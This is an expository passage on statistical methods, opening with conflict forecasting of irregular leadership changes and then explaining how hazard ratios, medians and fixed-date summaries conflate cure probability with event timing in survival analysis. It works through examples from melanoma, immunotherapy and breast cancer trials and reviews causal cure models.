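Beger and colleagues chose to put variables that differ mainly between countries, such as national income, into the risk part of their models, and most of those that change from month to month, such as protests, into the timing part. Because of that choice, the estimates can't show that protests affect only timing. Svolik could report that development had no effect on timing because that model allowed development to affect both risk and timing. Few of the risk estimates in Beger and colleagues' models are precise. Across the seven models, 4 of 22 risk coefficients are significant at the 5% level, compared with 9 of 21 timing coefficients.

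"Immune" also means something weaker here than in the studies of prisoners and democracies, because Beger and colleagues apply it to a country in a particular month. Canada might be immune in 2014 and at risk in 2015 if a disaster changed its circumstances. Since the probability can be revised every month, it describes a country's present condition and can't be read as the chance that the country will ever have an irregular change of leader.

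Beger and colleagues tested the combined forecast on data from May 2012 to March 2014, which they had not used for fitting. Given a random country-month with an irregular change and another without one, the forecast assigns the first a higher probability 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the test period contained only eight country-months with such a change and 3,764 without one. At the threshold they chose, the model raised an alarm for about a quarter of the changes, and about half of its alarms fell within six months of one.

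For April to September 2014, the highest forecasts were 28% for Ukraine, 19% for Bosnia and Herzegovina and 10% for Yemen. The team then published six-month forecasts regularly, and by 2015, according to Ward and Beger (2017), it was issuing new ones every month. Yemen fell from third in mid-2014 to 33rd in the forecast for the first half of 2015, but its president resigned that January after rebels had taken the capital.

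Predictive Heuristics' *When forecasting goes wrong (maybe)* (2015), the forecasters' own review, traces the fall in rank to changes in the data and models. The forecasters had added data from the 1990s, when far fewer news reports were available to count, and had dropped some variables that did not go back that far. They had also replaced some suspicious values for the share of Yemen's population excluded from political power. The source data ended in 2010 with a share of zero, and an automatic procedure had filled in about 0.2 for the following years. Yemen ranked high only with the shorter data, the older models and the suspicious values together, so the better-looking 2014 forecast had partly used a number that was probably wrong.

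## What hazard ratios, medians and fixed dates hide

The hazard ratio is the most commonly reported measure in survival analysis, according to *Towards the Revival of Survival Ratio* (2026). Many studies also report the median time to the event, or the share of cases in which it has happened by a fixed date. Each of these numbers mixes the event's probability with its timing, so a reader usually can't recover the two effects from just one of them.

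### Three groups

The mixing starts with the hazard of a population that includes cured cases. Let f_u(t) be the density of event times among susceptible cases, meaning the speed at which S_u(t) is falling at time t. Cured cases contribute no events, so the density for the whole population is p·f_u(t). The hazard counts only cases that are still event-free, so it equals this density divided by S(t):

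h(t) = p·f_u(t) / (1 − p + p·S_u(t))

The population hazard is the hazard of a susceptible case multiplied by the share of event-free cases that are susceptible. That share shrinks over time, as it did in the flawed batch of pumps.

Suppose 60% of the cases in group A are susceptible, and susceptible cases have the event at a constant rate of 0.1 a year. Group B has the same rate, but only 30% of its cases are susceptible. Group C has the same susceptible share as A, but a rate of 0.05 a year. Compared with A, group B has half as many events, and group C has just as many, but they happen later.

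The ratio of B's hazard to A's is

h_B(t) / h_A(t) = (p_B / p_A) × (1 − p_A + p_A·S_u(t)) / (1 − p_B + p_B·S_u(t))

At the start S_u(t) is 1, so the second fraction is 1 and the ratio is p_B / p_A, or 0.5. Much later S_u(t) is close to zero, and the ratio approaches the odds ratio, (p_B / p_A) × (1 − p_A) / (1 − p_B), which is about 0.29. The ratio falls because the susceptible share of people who haven't yet had the event shrinks proportionally faster in B. Over 20 years it drops from 60% to 17% in A and from 30% to 5.5% in B.

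C's hazard also starts at half of A's, which is the conditional hazard ratio. But A's susceptible cases have their events sooner. At year 20, 36% of C's event-free cases are still susceptible, against 17% of A's, which outweighs C's lower rate. The ratio of C's hazard to A's passes 1 at about year 19 and reaches 5.5 by year 50. The later years alone would make C's treatment look harmful, although C has had fewer events than A at every date. C's hazard is higher late on because the events its treatment postponed are still to come. If every case were susceptible, the susceptible share would be 100% in both groups and the ratio would stay at 0.5.

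A milder version of this drift appears when nobody is cured but some people are at higher risk than others. *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice* attributes several defects of the hazard ratio to high-risk people leaving the two groups at different speeds. *Revisiting the hazards of hazard ratios through simulations and case studies* simulates 1,000 samples per scenario and shows the yearly hazard ratios changing as the share of high-risk people falls faster in one group than in the other. A cured fraction is the extreme case, because some people have no risk.

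### How the Cox estimate depends on follow-up

An ordinary Cox regression reduces all this to one hazard ratio, which is roughly an average of the ratios over the whole follow-up, weighted toward periods with many events. The next table gives the ratio at each moment beside the estimate a Cox regression would produce if the study stopped then. It assumes two very large groups of equal size and no dropout.

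| Years of follow-up | B against A, at that moment | B against A, Cox estimate | C against A, at that moment | C against A, Cox estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 1.05 | 0.63 |
| 50 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 5.48 | 0.79 |

After five years of follow-up, the two treatments look about equally good, with estimated hazard ratios of 0.47 and 0.53. After fifty years the estimates are 0.40 and 0.79, although neither treatment has changed. Dropout and staggered recruitment also change how much weight the estimate gives to each period of follow-up, so two trials of the same treatment can report different hazard ratios just because patients in one were followed for longer.

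Longer follow-up can make a real effect harder to detect. The log-rank test, the usual test for a difference between two survival curves, adds up, event by event, how far one group's events fall short of the number expected if both groups had the same hazard. When C is compared with A, C's shortfall grows until year 19. After that, C has more events than expected, and by year 50 the shortfall has shrunk by a third. In simulations with 10,000 datasets per setting, Bi, Ghosh and Selukar (2026, *A comparative study of two-sample hypothesis tests*) found that when both groups included long-term survivors and the treatment affected the timing of events, the power of the log-rank test (its chance of detecting the effect) rose and then fell as follow-up lengthened. The power of a parametric cure model kept rising and was the highest at the longest follow-up.

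The comparison favored the cure model, because the simulated data came from the kind of model it assumes, but it still did worst in some settings with short follow-up. When both groups had a cured fraction and the treatment changed only that fraction, every method had little power, even with 500 patients per group and an odds ratio of 1.5. Bi and colleagues did not simulate treatments whose two effects go in opposite directions. They offer a numerical tool that planners can use to check in advance whether the log-rank test is likely to lose power with time.

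The hazard ratio can stay constant over time even when some cases are cured, as in the basic promotion-time model described earlier. But this requires the effects on probability and timing to occur in a fixed combination. To keep the hazard at exactly half of A's, a treatment would have to raise the plateau from 0.40 to 0.63 (the square root of 0.40), reducing incidence from 60% to 37%, and raise the median event time among susceptible cases from 6.9 to 8.1 years.

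### Medians, fixed dates and average times

The other common summaries describe the same three groups as follows.

| Summary | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ever have the event | 60% | 30% | 60% |
| Median time, susceptible cases | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 13.9 years |
| Median time, all cases | 17.9 years | never | 35.8 years |
| Event by year 5 | 23.6% | 11.8% | 13.3% |
| Event by year 20 | 51.9% | 25.9% | 37.9% |
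| Event by year 50 | 59.6% | 29.8% | 55.1% |
| Average event-free time, first 5 years | 4.36 years | 4.68 years | 4.65 years |
| Average event-free time, first 50 years | 26.0 years | 38.0 years | 31.0 years |

The overall median is the time by which half of all cases have had the event. Group B has no overall median because only 30% of its cases will ever have the event. Where the overall median exists, it can reflect probability more than timing. In group A it is 17.9 years, although half of the susceptible cases have had the event within seven years. If A's incidence fell from 60% to 51% and its event times stayed the same, the overall median would rise to 39 years. At an incidence of 50% or less, there would be no overall median. The median among susceptible cases doesn't reflect probability. It is the same in A and B, although B has half as many events.

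The share of cases with an event by a fixed date is easier to understand. *Standardised survival probabilities* argues that differences in survival at fixed times can be more informative than hazard ratios, partly because a patient can't learn how large the risk is from a ratio. But the comparison depends on the date. B and C are close at year 5, at 11.8% and 13.3%, but by year 50 they have reached 29.8% and 55.1%, a gap that can't be predicted from the five-year figures.

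Restricted mean survival time, the average event-free time up to a chosen horizon, uses the whole curve up to that horizon, but differences between groups still depend on the horizon chosen. Compared with A, a case in B gains an average of 0.32 years over the first five years and a case in C gains 0.29. Over fifty years, the gains are 12.0 and 5.1 years. C's gain cannot exceed six years, because 60% of its cases gain ten years each on average and the rest gain nothing. B's gain grows by about 0.3 years for each year added to the horizon.

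*A two-sample comparison of mean survival times of uncured sub-populations* (Dobler and Musta, 2023) gives an example in which the choice of horizon reverses the ranking of two treatments. One treatment cures 20% of patients, and the others live 24 months on average. The alternative cures nobody, but its patients live 60 months on average. All uncured patients die within ten years. Over 120 months, the average survival time with the first treatment is 0.8 × 24 + 0.2 × 120 = 43.2 months, which is 16.8 months less than with the alternative. Over 240 months it is 7.2 months more, and the two averages are equal at 204 months. Nobody in either group dies between the tenth and the twentieth year, so those years add no information about either treatment. The ranking changes only because a longer horizon includes more time for each cured patient.

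### Sex and the recurrence of thin melanoma

In real data, the two effects can cancel so completely that an ordinary analysis finds no effect, as happened with age in tonsil cancer. Webb, Ma and Lô (2022), in *Penalized likelihood estimation of a mixture cure Cox model*, report an even larger contrast for sex. They studied 2,968 Australian patients diagnosed between 1992 and 2014 with melanomas no more than 1 mm thick. Only 6.7% had a recorded recurrence. They fitted one cure model with their own method, another with existing software, and an ordinary Cox model. For each model, they started with six factors and removed the weakest until only statistically significant ones remained.

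The table shows which factors survived and where. In the two cure models, the hazard ratios apply only to susceptible patients.

| Factor | Cure model, new method | Cure model, existing software | Ordinary Cox model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male sex | Odds ratio 7.57, hazard ratio 0.15 | Not significant | Not significant |
| Tumor on the leg, not the arm | Odds ratio 0.28, hazard ratio 4.98 | Not significant | Not significant |
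| Thicker than 0.8 mm | Odds ratio 1.98 | Hazard ratio 2.24 | Hazard ratio 1.59 |
| Dividing cells in the tumor | Odds ratio 2.86 | Hazard ratio 3.29 | Hazard ratio 2.25 |
| Ulceration | Hazard ratio 2.38 | Odds ratio 3.01 | Hazard ratio 2.38 |
| Tumor on the trunk, not the arm | Hazard ratio 2.46 | Odds ratio 1.93 | Hazard ratio 1.89 |
| Tumor on the head or neck, not the arm | Hazard ratio 2.80 | Hazard ratio 2.92 | Hazard ratio 2.13 |

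By the new method's estimates, men are far more likely than women to be susceptible (odds ratio 7.57), but susceptible men relapse much later (hazard ratio 0.15). A Cox model could miss both effects because they offset each other. For example, if 5% of women were susceptible, 28% of otherwise similar men would be. By the time half of the susceptible women had relapsed, only 10% of the susceptible men would have. The shares of all women and all men who had relapsed would then be nearly equal, at 2.5% and 2.8%.

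The same arithmetic is a reason for caution, because under the model another 26% of men, but only 2.5% of women, would eventually relapse after that point. The estimate for men would then depend largely on recurrences that nobody has yet observed, in a study where fewer than 7% of all patients had relapsed. The second cure model, fitted to the same patients, has no effect of sex in either part.

The models also disagree about factors other than sex. In one cure model, thickness and dividing cells affect only whether the cancer returns, while ulceration and a tumor on the trunk affect only when it returns. The other cure model reverses these effects. In all three models, these four factors are bad signs, but the data don't establish whether they make recurrence more likely or earlier. Stepwise removal exaggerates the contrast between the cure models, because a factor that narrowly misses significance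 in one part of a model is dropped from that part, and its effect may then appear in the other part.

Webb and colleagues have some reason to prefer their own method. In their simulations, the existing software consistently overestimated the cured fraction, while the new method was close to the truth in most settings. But the simulated cured fractions were about 5%, 20% and 60%, lower than the share that seems likely for thin melanoma. The simulated data also came from a mixture of known proportions, so they can't show whether the melanoma patients follow such a model.

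Predictions for a fixed date avoid the question of which part of the model a factor belongs in. In the new method's fit, a patient with a tumor up to 0.8 mm thick and otherwise average traits has a 5% chance of recurrence within five years and 7% within ten. For thicker tumors, the chances are 9% and 12%. But these predictions still depend on the model. Both the existing software and the Cox model predicted fewer recurrences.

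### Immunotherapy trials reanalyzed

Immune checkpoint inhibitors are drugs that help the immune system attack a cancer. In trials against chemotherapy, survival on these drugs is often no better or even worse at first, but their survival curve later moves above the chemotherapy curve and levels off. Some patients seem to benefit little, while others do well for years. A method called Cox-TEL splits a published hazard ratio into estimates of a short-term hazard ratio for patients without long-term survival and the difference between the trial arms in the proportion of long-term survivors. It needs only the hazard ratio with its confidence interval and survival probabilities read off the published curves.

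*Analysis of Cancer Survival Associated With Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors After Statistical Adjustment* (Lin, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) applied Cox-TEL to 13 trial publications: seven on lung cancer, three on melanoma and three on urinary tract cancer. The table gives the pooled results with 95% intervals.

| Event | Published hazard ratio | Short-term hazard ratio | Extra long-term survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
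| Death | 0.75 (0.70–0.81) | 0.86 (0.81–0.92) | 8 points (6–10) |
| Progression of the cancer, or death | 0.77 (0.64–0.91) | 1.02 (0.84–1.24) | 10 points (6–14) |

The split suggests that immunotherapy keeps about one patient in ten free of progression who would have progressed on chemotherapy, and that the average timing hardly differs for the rest. A doctor could misread the hazard ratio of 0.77 as meaning that every patient's risk of progression is about a quarter lower. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of patients on chemotherapy and 15% on immunotherapy never progress, and that the timing is identical for everyone else. The population hazard ratio would start at 0.89 and fall to 0.30. Such a trial could produce a single estimate of 0.77 even though immunotherapy did not delay progression among the patients who progressed.

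The separate figures also differ between trials. In CheckMate 066, a melanoma trial, the short-term hazard ratio for progression was 0.60, and the drug also added 20 points to long-term survival. In KEYNOTE-045, a trial in urinary tract cancer, the short-term ratio was 1.34, with an interval from 1.10 to 1.62, although the drug added about 9 points to long-term survival. The pooled ratio of 1.02, with an interval from 0.84 to 1.24, is not by itself evidence of harm to short-term disease control, though Lin and colleagues read it as a signal of possible harm. The pooled ratio for lung cancer, 1.12 with an interval from 1.02 to 1.24, is better evidence that patients without long-term benefit progressed sooner than their counterparts on chemotherapy. It does not establish that the drugs caused this, because the patients without long-term benefit in the two groups may not be comparable.

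It is uncertain how far the results extend to other trials, because Lin and colleagues included a trial only if the curves in both groups had visibly levelled off. Nine of the trials they screened did not meet this criterion. One included trial, KEYNOTE-042, had a median follow-up of less than two years, so its plateau may still fall. Patients in the chemotherapy groups also often received immunotherapy later, which complicates the comparison of deaths. Lin and colleagues therefore suspect that the figure of 8 points for deaths is too low and that the 10 points for progression are closer to the truth.

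Yu Shyr, one of the developers of Cox-TEL, warned researchers not to "blindly use" the Cox model in immunotherapy trials (Vanderbilt University Medical Center, *method proposed to correct misinterpretations of long term survival rates for immunotherapies*, 2021). But Tai, Wang and Wells point out in *Estimand-based Inference in Presence of Long-Term Survivors* (2024) that Cox-TEL requires the hazards of the two groups' susceptible patients to stay in a constant ratio, which may hold in only some trials.

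### Replacements and what they give up

Most proposed replacements report two numbers, one for long-term survival and one for the timing of events among everyone else. Dobler and Musta prefer the difference between the cured fractions and the difference between the mean event times of the uncured. A mean in months is easier to explain than a hazard ratio, and it doesn't require the ratio to be constant over time. But this approach requires follow-up that lasts beyond the latest possible event. If the study stops earlier, the estimate counts late events as cures and leaves them out of the mean.

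The 2024 paper by Tai, Wang and Wells replaces the mean with a curve. The method compares pairs of susceptible patients, one treated and one control. The curve's value at time t is the probability that the treated patient outlasts the control patient minus the probability of the reverse, counting only pairs in which the earlier event has happened by t. When the slope of the curve changes sign, the group with the higher hazard has changed. The curve can therefore show that a treatment is worse at first and better later, which a mean would hide. But a curve is harder to quote than a single number, and this method also needs either long follow-up or an extrapolation of the tail.

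In *A Milestone-Based Framework for Characterizing Time-Varying Treatment Effects in Immunotherapy Trials*, Tai, Wang and colleagues (2026) replace the idea of cure with survival past a time that matters to doctors, such as five years. They report the share of patients who survive past it and draw a survival curve for those who don't. In CheckMate 067, a trial in advanced melanoma, 52% of patients on nivolumab plus ipilimumab were alive at five years, against 26% on ipilimumab alone. Among patients who died within five years, the survival curve for the combination was lower for much of that period, meaning that those patients tended to die sooner. These figures require no extrapolation, but a treatment can increase survival past a milestone just by delaying events. With a milestone at year 20, group C has 14 percentage points more "long-term survivors" than A, although both have the same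 cured fraction. The mean time of events before the milestone is only 1.5 years later in C than in A, although the true delay among susceptible cases is ten years.

*Towards the Revival of Survival Ratio* keeps a single measure but lets it change with time. One version is the ratio of the two groups' cumulative incidences, the shares that have had the event by each date. This ratio is 0.5 at every date for B against A, but for C against A it rises from 0.5 at the start to 0.56 at year 5 and 0.92 at year 50, approaching 1 without crossing it. Plotted over a long enough period, the ratio therefore distinguishes fewer events from later ones, and unlike the hazard ratio, it never makes C look harmful. If the ratio crosses 1, one group had fewer events at first but more in total later. The paper reports such a crossing in a breast cancer screening trial, in what it calls a descriptive analysis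 of a selected cohort. With only five years of data, though, the ratios would be 0.50 for B and 0.56 for C, and a reader could easily attribute the difference to chance.

Li, Li and Chen (2024), in *Bayesian Inference of A Unified Estimand under Survival Models with Cure Fraction*, go the other way and merge the two effects on purpose. Their measure is the probability that a treated patient lives longer than an untreated one, minus the probability of the reverse. If the hazards of uncured patients are in a constant ratio r, and patients differ in nothing but treatment, it equals

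Δ = (cured share if treated − cured share if untreated) + (product of the two uncured shares) × (1 − r) / (1 + r)

Δ is 0.30 for B against A, and all of it comes from the first term. Δ is 0.6 × 0.6 × 1/3, or 0.12, for C against A. Doubling the time to every event therefore gives the same Δ as raising the cured share from 40% to 52%.

Their reason for merging is statistical. Whether a censored patient is cured is unknown, so a model can fit a good result with either more cures or longer delays. Li and colleagues show that the two estimated coefficients are likely to be negatively correlated in a mixture cure model, so an error in one tends to come with an opposite error in the other. This may partly explain why the two thin melanoma fits placed factors in different parts of the model. A combined measure can show clearly that a treatment helps even when its separate effects on cure and timing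 are uncertain.

Δ does not account for how much longer the longer-lived patient survives. In an example from Dobler and Musta, one treatment cures 20% of patients, while the other cures nobody but lets its patients live a few months longer than the uncured patients on the first. Their measure, the Mann–Whitney effect, is Δ rescaled to run from 0 to 1. It is 0.2 for the first treatment, far below the 0.5 that would mean equality, and this corresponds to a Δ of −0.6. Yet many patients would surely choose the 20% chance of a cure.

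The next table applies the replacements to the three groups.

| Summary | B against A | C against A |
|---|---|---|
| Cured share, and hazard ratio among the susceptible | 30 points more; 1.0 | No change; 0.5 |
| Cured share, and mean event time among the susceptible | 30 points more; no change | No change; 10 years later |
| Event-free at year 20, and mean time of earlier events | 26 points more; no change | 14 points more; 1.5 years later |
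| Ratio of cumulative incidences | 0.50 at every date | 0.56 at year 5, 0.92 at year 50 |
| Average event-free time over 50 years | 12.0 years more | 5.1 years more |
| Δ | 0.30 | 0.12 |

Only the measures in the first two rows separate the effects completely, and only they require knowing the cured fraction. *Bayesian Causal Machine Learning for Cure Models* (2026) tries to achieve a similar separation with restricted mean survival time by splitting a treatment's effect into a cure part and a latency part.

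### When a merged summary is enough

Some decisions depend only on what happens by a certain date. A pump maker with a five-year warranty has to replace 300 seals from the flawed batch described at the start, and 300 from the batch in which every seal wears. The replacements cost the same whether the other seals would last another year or forever. The right summary is therefore the share of seals that fail by year five. A Kaplan–Meier curve that reaches year five is enough to estimate that share, and a cure model could only add assumptions.

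The distinction also matters more for some patients than for others. Dobler and Musta note that being cured and surviving ten years are very different outcomes for a child, but may be nearly the same for an elderly patient. A ten-year survival figure could therefore be enough for the older patient.

A hazard ratio can be an adequate summary when the analyst expects it to change only a little over time. Rufibach, Heinzmann and Monnet (2019), in *Integrating Phase 2 into Phase 3 based on an Intermediate Endpoint*, planned a trial in acute myeloid leukemia for a drug they assumed would cure more patients and delay deaths among the rest. They used a cure model to work out how many deaths the trial would need and how long it would take. They kept the log-rank test and the overall hazard ratio for the trial's result because they expected the ratio to stay nearly constant. They also suggested adding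 survival estimates for each year.

Their choice is reasonable for a trial with one main question, whether the drug improves survival. The log-rank test keeps its false-positive rate whatever the shape of the hazards. Regulators want the analysis fixed in advance, so the more specialized tests would require choosing weights or a time horizon before anyone has seen the curves. In earlier simulations that Rufibach and colleagues cite, with 40% cured in the control group and more in the treated group, the log-rank test was only modestly less powerful than the alternative tests. They warn that this may not hold when hazards cross or the curves separate late, both of which can happen in immunotherapy trials.

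A merged summary is valid only for the period it covers. For example, B and C have similar five-year risks, 11.8% and 13.3%, but by year 20, 25.9% of B and 37.9% of C have had the event.

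## Why later events among the uncured need not mean that treatment delays them

Suppose a trial finds that treatment cures more patients, and that the patients it fails to cure relapse later than the uncured patients in the control group. Treatment may not have delayed anyone's relapse. By curing some patients, it changes who is left to relapse, and this can shift the average relapse time even if each remaining relapse happens when it would have without treatment.

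Suppose that, without treatment, half the patients with a certain cancer relapse after 2 years and the other half after 10, so the mean time to relapse is 6 years. If a drug cures all the patients who would have relapsed at 2 years and does nothing for the rest, the uncured patients in the treated group all relapse at 10 years. When the uncured patients in the two groups are compared, the drug would seem to delay relapse by 4 years, even though no patient relapses later than they would have without it. If the drug instead cured only the patients who would have relapsed at 10 years, the mean among the uncured would fall to 2 years and the drug would seem to bring relapse forward, again without changing when any uncured patient relapses.

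Randomization makes the treated and control groups alike at the start, but treatment then influences which patients are cured, so the uncured patients in the two groups need not be alike. In their tutorial *Implementing the principal stratum strategy for intercurrent events with survival outcomes*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), statisticians at American universities and the US Food and Drug Administration, make the same point about any comparison of patients grouped by something that happened after treatment began.

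The latency coefficient of an ordinary cure model and the difference in mean event times that Dobler and Musta prefer both depend on such a comparison. The model can adjust for a trait that predicts both cure and speed of relapse only if the data include that trait.

This matters for the immunotherapy trials, where lung cancer patients without long-term benefit progressed sooner than their counterparts on chemotherapy. Suppose 95% of patients progress on chemotherapy and 85% on immunotherapy. Suppose also that the patients who progress only on chemotherapy do so after 20 months, and that everyone else who progresses does so after 6 months on either treatment. The mean time to progression among the uncured is then about 7.5 months on chemotherapy and 6 months on immunotherapy. Immunotherapy looks harmful in the short term, even though no patient progresses sooner on it than on chemotherapy.

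Some recent causal work still defines the timing effect by comparing the uncured. Li, Lanners and Engelhard (2026), in *Double Variable Importance Matching to Estimate Distinct Causal Effects on Event Probability*, match treated and untreated patients with similar recorded traits, then compare the mean event times of those in each group who have the event before a chosen horizon. They illustrate this with hypothetical curves in which treatment cures more patients but shortens the mean event time, as in the example above. The comparison correctly describes what happens to the patients each treatment fails. It shows an effect on individual patients' timing only if the matching captures every trait that links being cured to relapsing early or late. The paper's simulations can't show what happens when the matching misses such a trait, because the simulated event times depend only on treatment,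 recorded traits and chance.

### Four groups of patients

One solution is to sort patients by what would happen to them under each treatment. *A Bayesian Approach to Causal Cure Models* (Torrini, Amico and colleagues, 2026) names the four possibilities as follows.

| Group | If treated | If untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Always-cured | Never has the event | Never has the event |
| Protected | Never has the event | Has the event |
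| Harmed | Has the event | Never has the event |
| Always-uncured | Has the event | Has the event |

Treatment doesn't change which group a patient belongs to. The uncured patients in the treated arm are the always-uncured and the harmed, while those in the control arm are the always-uncured and the protected. Comparing the uncured across arms therefore mixes any effect on timing with differences between harmed and protected patients. This can happen even when the cured fractions are equal, since a treatment could protect 10% of patients and harm another 10%.

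Wang, Deng and Zhou (2024), in *Causal inference for time-to-event data with a cured subpopulation*, propose measuring the timing effect only in the always-uncured group. They define it in two ways, as the difference in risk at each date and as the difference in mean survival time. In the example, the always-uncured are the fast cases, who relapse at 2 years with or without the drug, so both differences are zero.

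Statisticians had already met this problem in studies where some patients die before investigators can measure the outcome. For example, a treatment's effect on quality of life after a year has no meaning for a patient who would be dead by then. Deng, Chang and Zhou (2021) explain in *Causal Inference with Truncation-by-Death and Unmeasured Confounding* that the survivors in the two groups have different characteristics, so comparing them can give a biased answer. The remedy is to estimate the effect only among patients who would survive under either treatment.

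### What the always-uncured effect requires

Nobody sees a patient's outcome under both treatments, so the always-uncured can't be identified. A treated patient who relapses may be always-uncured or harmed, and an untreated patient who relapses may be always-uncured or protected. A patient whose follow-up ends without a relapse could belong to any of the four groups.

A trial with long enough follow-up can estimate the cured fraction in each arm, but those fractions don't determine the sizes of the groups. Suppose 60% of untreated patients and 40% of treated patients relapse. The always-uncured could then make up anywhere from 0% to 40% of patients. To get a single figure, investigators usually assume monotonicity, which here means that treatment harms nobody. All the treated patients who relapse are then always-uncured, so that group makes up 40% of patients, the protected 20% and the always-cured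 40%. Torrini and colleagues also allow a weaker form, in which treatment may protect patients with some recorded traits and harm patients with others, but cannot do both among patients with the same traits.

Monotonicity alone does not determine the timing effect. In this trial, a third of the untreated patients who relapse are protected, and the data don't show which third. Suppose six typical untreated patients relapse after 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 years, and the mean among treated patients who relapse is also 3.5 years. If the two latest relapses belong to protected patients, the untreated mean for the always-uncured is 2.5 years and treatment delays relapse by a year. If the two earliest belong to them, the untreated mean is 4.5 years and treatment hastens relapse by a year.

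Wang and colleagues separate the groups with a "substitutional variable". This is a trait that helps predict which group a patient belongs to but has no further connection with when the event happens. Suppose that in the cancer example a quarter of patients carry a genetic marker of this kind. Everyone relapses without the drug. With it, 80% of carriers and 40% of non-carriers relapse. Under monotonicity, the always-uncured therefore make up 80% of untreated relapses among carriers and 40% among non-carriers. If the untreated mean times are 3.6 years for carriers and 6.8 for non-carriers, then

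0.8a + 0.2b = 3.6 and 0.4a + 0.6b = 6.8

where a is the mean for the always-uncured and b the mean for the protected. The solution is a = 2 and b = 10. Treated patients who relapse also do so at 2 years, so the drug has no effect on timing.

The calculation fails if the marker also makes tumors grow faster or slower within a group, because a and b then differ between carriers and non-carriers. It is hard to find a trait that predicts whether a cancer returns but is otherwise unrelated to how fast it grows, and hard to confirm from the data that a candidate qualifies.

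Torrini and colleagues replace this variable with a model. They assume that event times within each group follow a Cox model and prove that the data can then separate the groups, under some conditions on how group membership varies with patients' traits. The proof needs at least five continuous traits, such as blood pressure. When such conditions fail, their Bayesian method still produces an estimate, but the estimate depends more heavily on the form of the model and on the prior, the distribution representing the analyst's assumptions before seeing the data.

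They compared the two methods in simulated studies of 2,000 patients, with 100 datasets for each setting. The table gives the effect of treatment on average event-free time, up to 30 time units, in the always-uncured group.

| Simulated data | True effect | Average estimate, Wang and colleagues' method | Average estimate, Torrini and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 2.01 | 2.08 | 1.94 |
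| The substitutional variable also affects event times | 1.50 | 1.06 | 1.37 |
| Monotonicity fails | 2.00 | 1.65 | 1.56 |

The model-based method performs better when the substitutional variable is invalid, but neither method performs well when monotonicity fails. Both then estimate that about 37% of patients are always uncured, when the true share is 29%. Their estimates of the difference in cured fractions remain accurate, because that difference doesn't depend on who belongs to which group.

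### Splitting the average gain

In *Bayesian Causal Machine Learning for Cure Models*, Linero, Rubio and Basak avoid having to identify the groups. They take the restricted mean survival time up to a horizon t and split treatment's effect on it into a cure component and a latency component. Let p₀ and p₁ be the incidence without and with treatment, and let m₀ and m₁ be the average event-free time up to t among uncured patients. A cured patient contributes the full t, so the average for everyone is (1 − p)t + p·m. The two components are

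cure component = (p₀ − p₁) × [t − (m₀ + m₁)/2]

latency component = (m₁ − m₀) × (p₀ + p₁)/2

and they add up to the total effect. Linero and colleagues calculate both for patients with given recorded traits, then average over all patients.

In the cancer example, p₀ is 1, p₁ is 0.5, m₀ is 6 years and m₁ is 2. With a 20-year horizon, treated patients average 11 event-free years and untreated patients 6, a gain of 5 years. The formulas come from imagining that the cure probability and the event times could be changed separately. Raising the cured share to half adds 7 years with the untreated event times and 9 with the treated ones, so the cure component is the average, 8 years. Replacing the untreated event times with the treated ones subtracts 4 years if nobody is cured and 2 if half are, so the latency component is the average, −3 years.

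The split of +8 and −3 is arithmetically correct, but the drug made nobody relapse sooner. All 5 years come from curing the slow cases, who gain ten years each and make up half of the patients. The selection problem has moved into the latency component. Linero and colleagues derive a formula for this. If treatment harms nobody, then

latency component = (p₀ + p₁)/2 × [D + (p₀ − p₁)/p₀ × (B_au − B_pr)]

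Here D is treatment's true effect on event-free time in the always-uncured group. B_au and B_pr are the average event-free times that the always-uncured and the protected would have without treatment. In the example, D is zero, but B_au is 2 and B_pr is 10, so the result is 0.75 × 0.5 × (2 − 10) = −3.

The next table applies the formulas to four drugs for the same cancer. The last column shows what each drug does to the relapse time of a patient it cannot cure.

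| Drug | Total gain | Cure component | Latency component | True delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cures all slow cases | 5 years | 8 | −3 | None |
| Cures all fast cases | 9 years | 6 | 3 | None |
| Cures half of each type | 7 years | 7 | 0 | None |
| Cures all slow cases and delays fast ones | 7 years | 7 | 0 | 4 years |

A latency component of zero can therefore mean that the drug has no effect on timing, or that selection exactly offsets a delay of four years. Provided treatment harms nobody, the selection term is zero when treatment leaves the cured share unchanged, or when the protected and the always-uncured would have relapsed equally early without treatment. In either case, the component is a reliable guide to the true delay.

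Recording the relapse type would solve this problem. If the drug cured nearly all the slow cases, and the few it missed still relapsed at 10 years, applying the formulas to each type separately would give a cure component of about 5 years and a latency component of zero. In real trials, the recorded traits only partly predict how fast a patient relapses. So an analyst can instead try a range of plausible values for B_au − B_pr and see how the implied delay changes, a check that Linero and colleagues suggest but do not carry out.

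Linero and colleagues reject a simpler split that counts each cure as a gain of the full 20-year horizon and assigns the remainder to latency. For the drug that cures half of each type, this split would give +10 for cure and −3 for latency, although selection plays no part. The −3 appears only because cured patients no longer spend any time alive and uncured. The components that Linero and colleagues propose avoid this error, but they regard these components as a way of standardizing the two arms' survival curves, not as separate mechanisms. Reading the components as mechanisms would require imagining that one part of the treatment could change who is cured while another changed only the timing.

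### Chemotherapy for breast cancer

Linero and colleagues apply the split to CALGB 40101, a randomized trial of two chemotherapy regimens for breast cancer. The trial tested whether paclitaxel, which has milder side effects, works about as well as cyclophosphamide combined with doxorubicin. They analyze disease-free survival in the 3,864 patients with complete records. The table shows the differences for paclitaxel compared with the combination, with 95% intervals.

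| Measure | Kaplan–Meier estimate | Cure model |
|---|---|---|
| Average disease-free time over 115 months | −2.39 months (−4.31 to −0.47) | −2.24 months (−4.14 to −0.33) |
| Cured share | −4.7 points (−10.7 to 1.3) | −3.9 points (−7.3 to −0.4) |

The latency component is indistinguishable from zero, and Linero and colleagues conclude that paclitaxel does worse mainly because it cures fewer patients. This is arithmetically plausible. If uncured patients average 55 disease-free months and cured patients average 60 more, a cure rate 3.9 percentage points lower reduces the overall mean by 0.039 × 60, or about 2.3 months, which is the whole loss.

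The evidence that the loss comes from cure is weaker than the evidence that there is a loss. The Kaplan–Meier interval for the cured share includes zero, and only the model's interval excludes it. The model is a flexible version of the promotion-time model, so early relapses also affect its estimate of cure, and it pulls differences between the treatments towards zero unless the data strongly support them. Both features narrow the interval, but they also make the division between cure and timing depend on the model.

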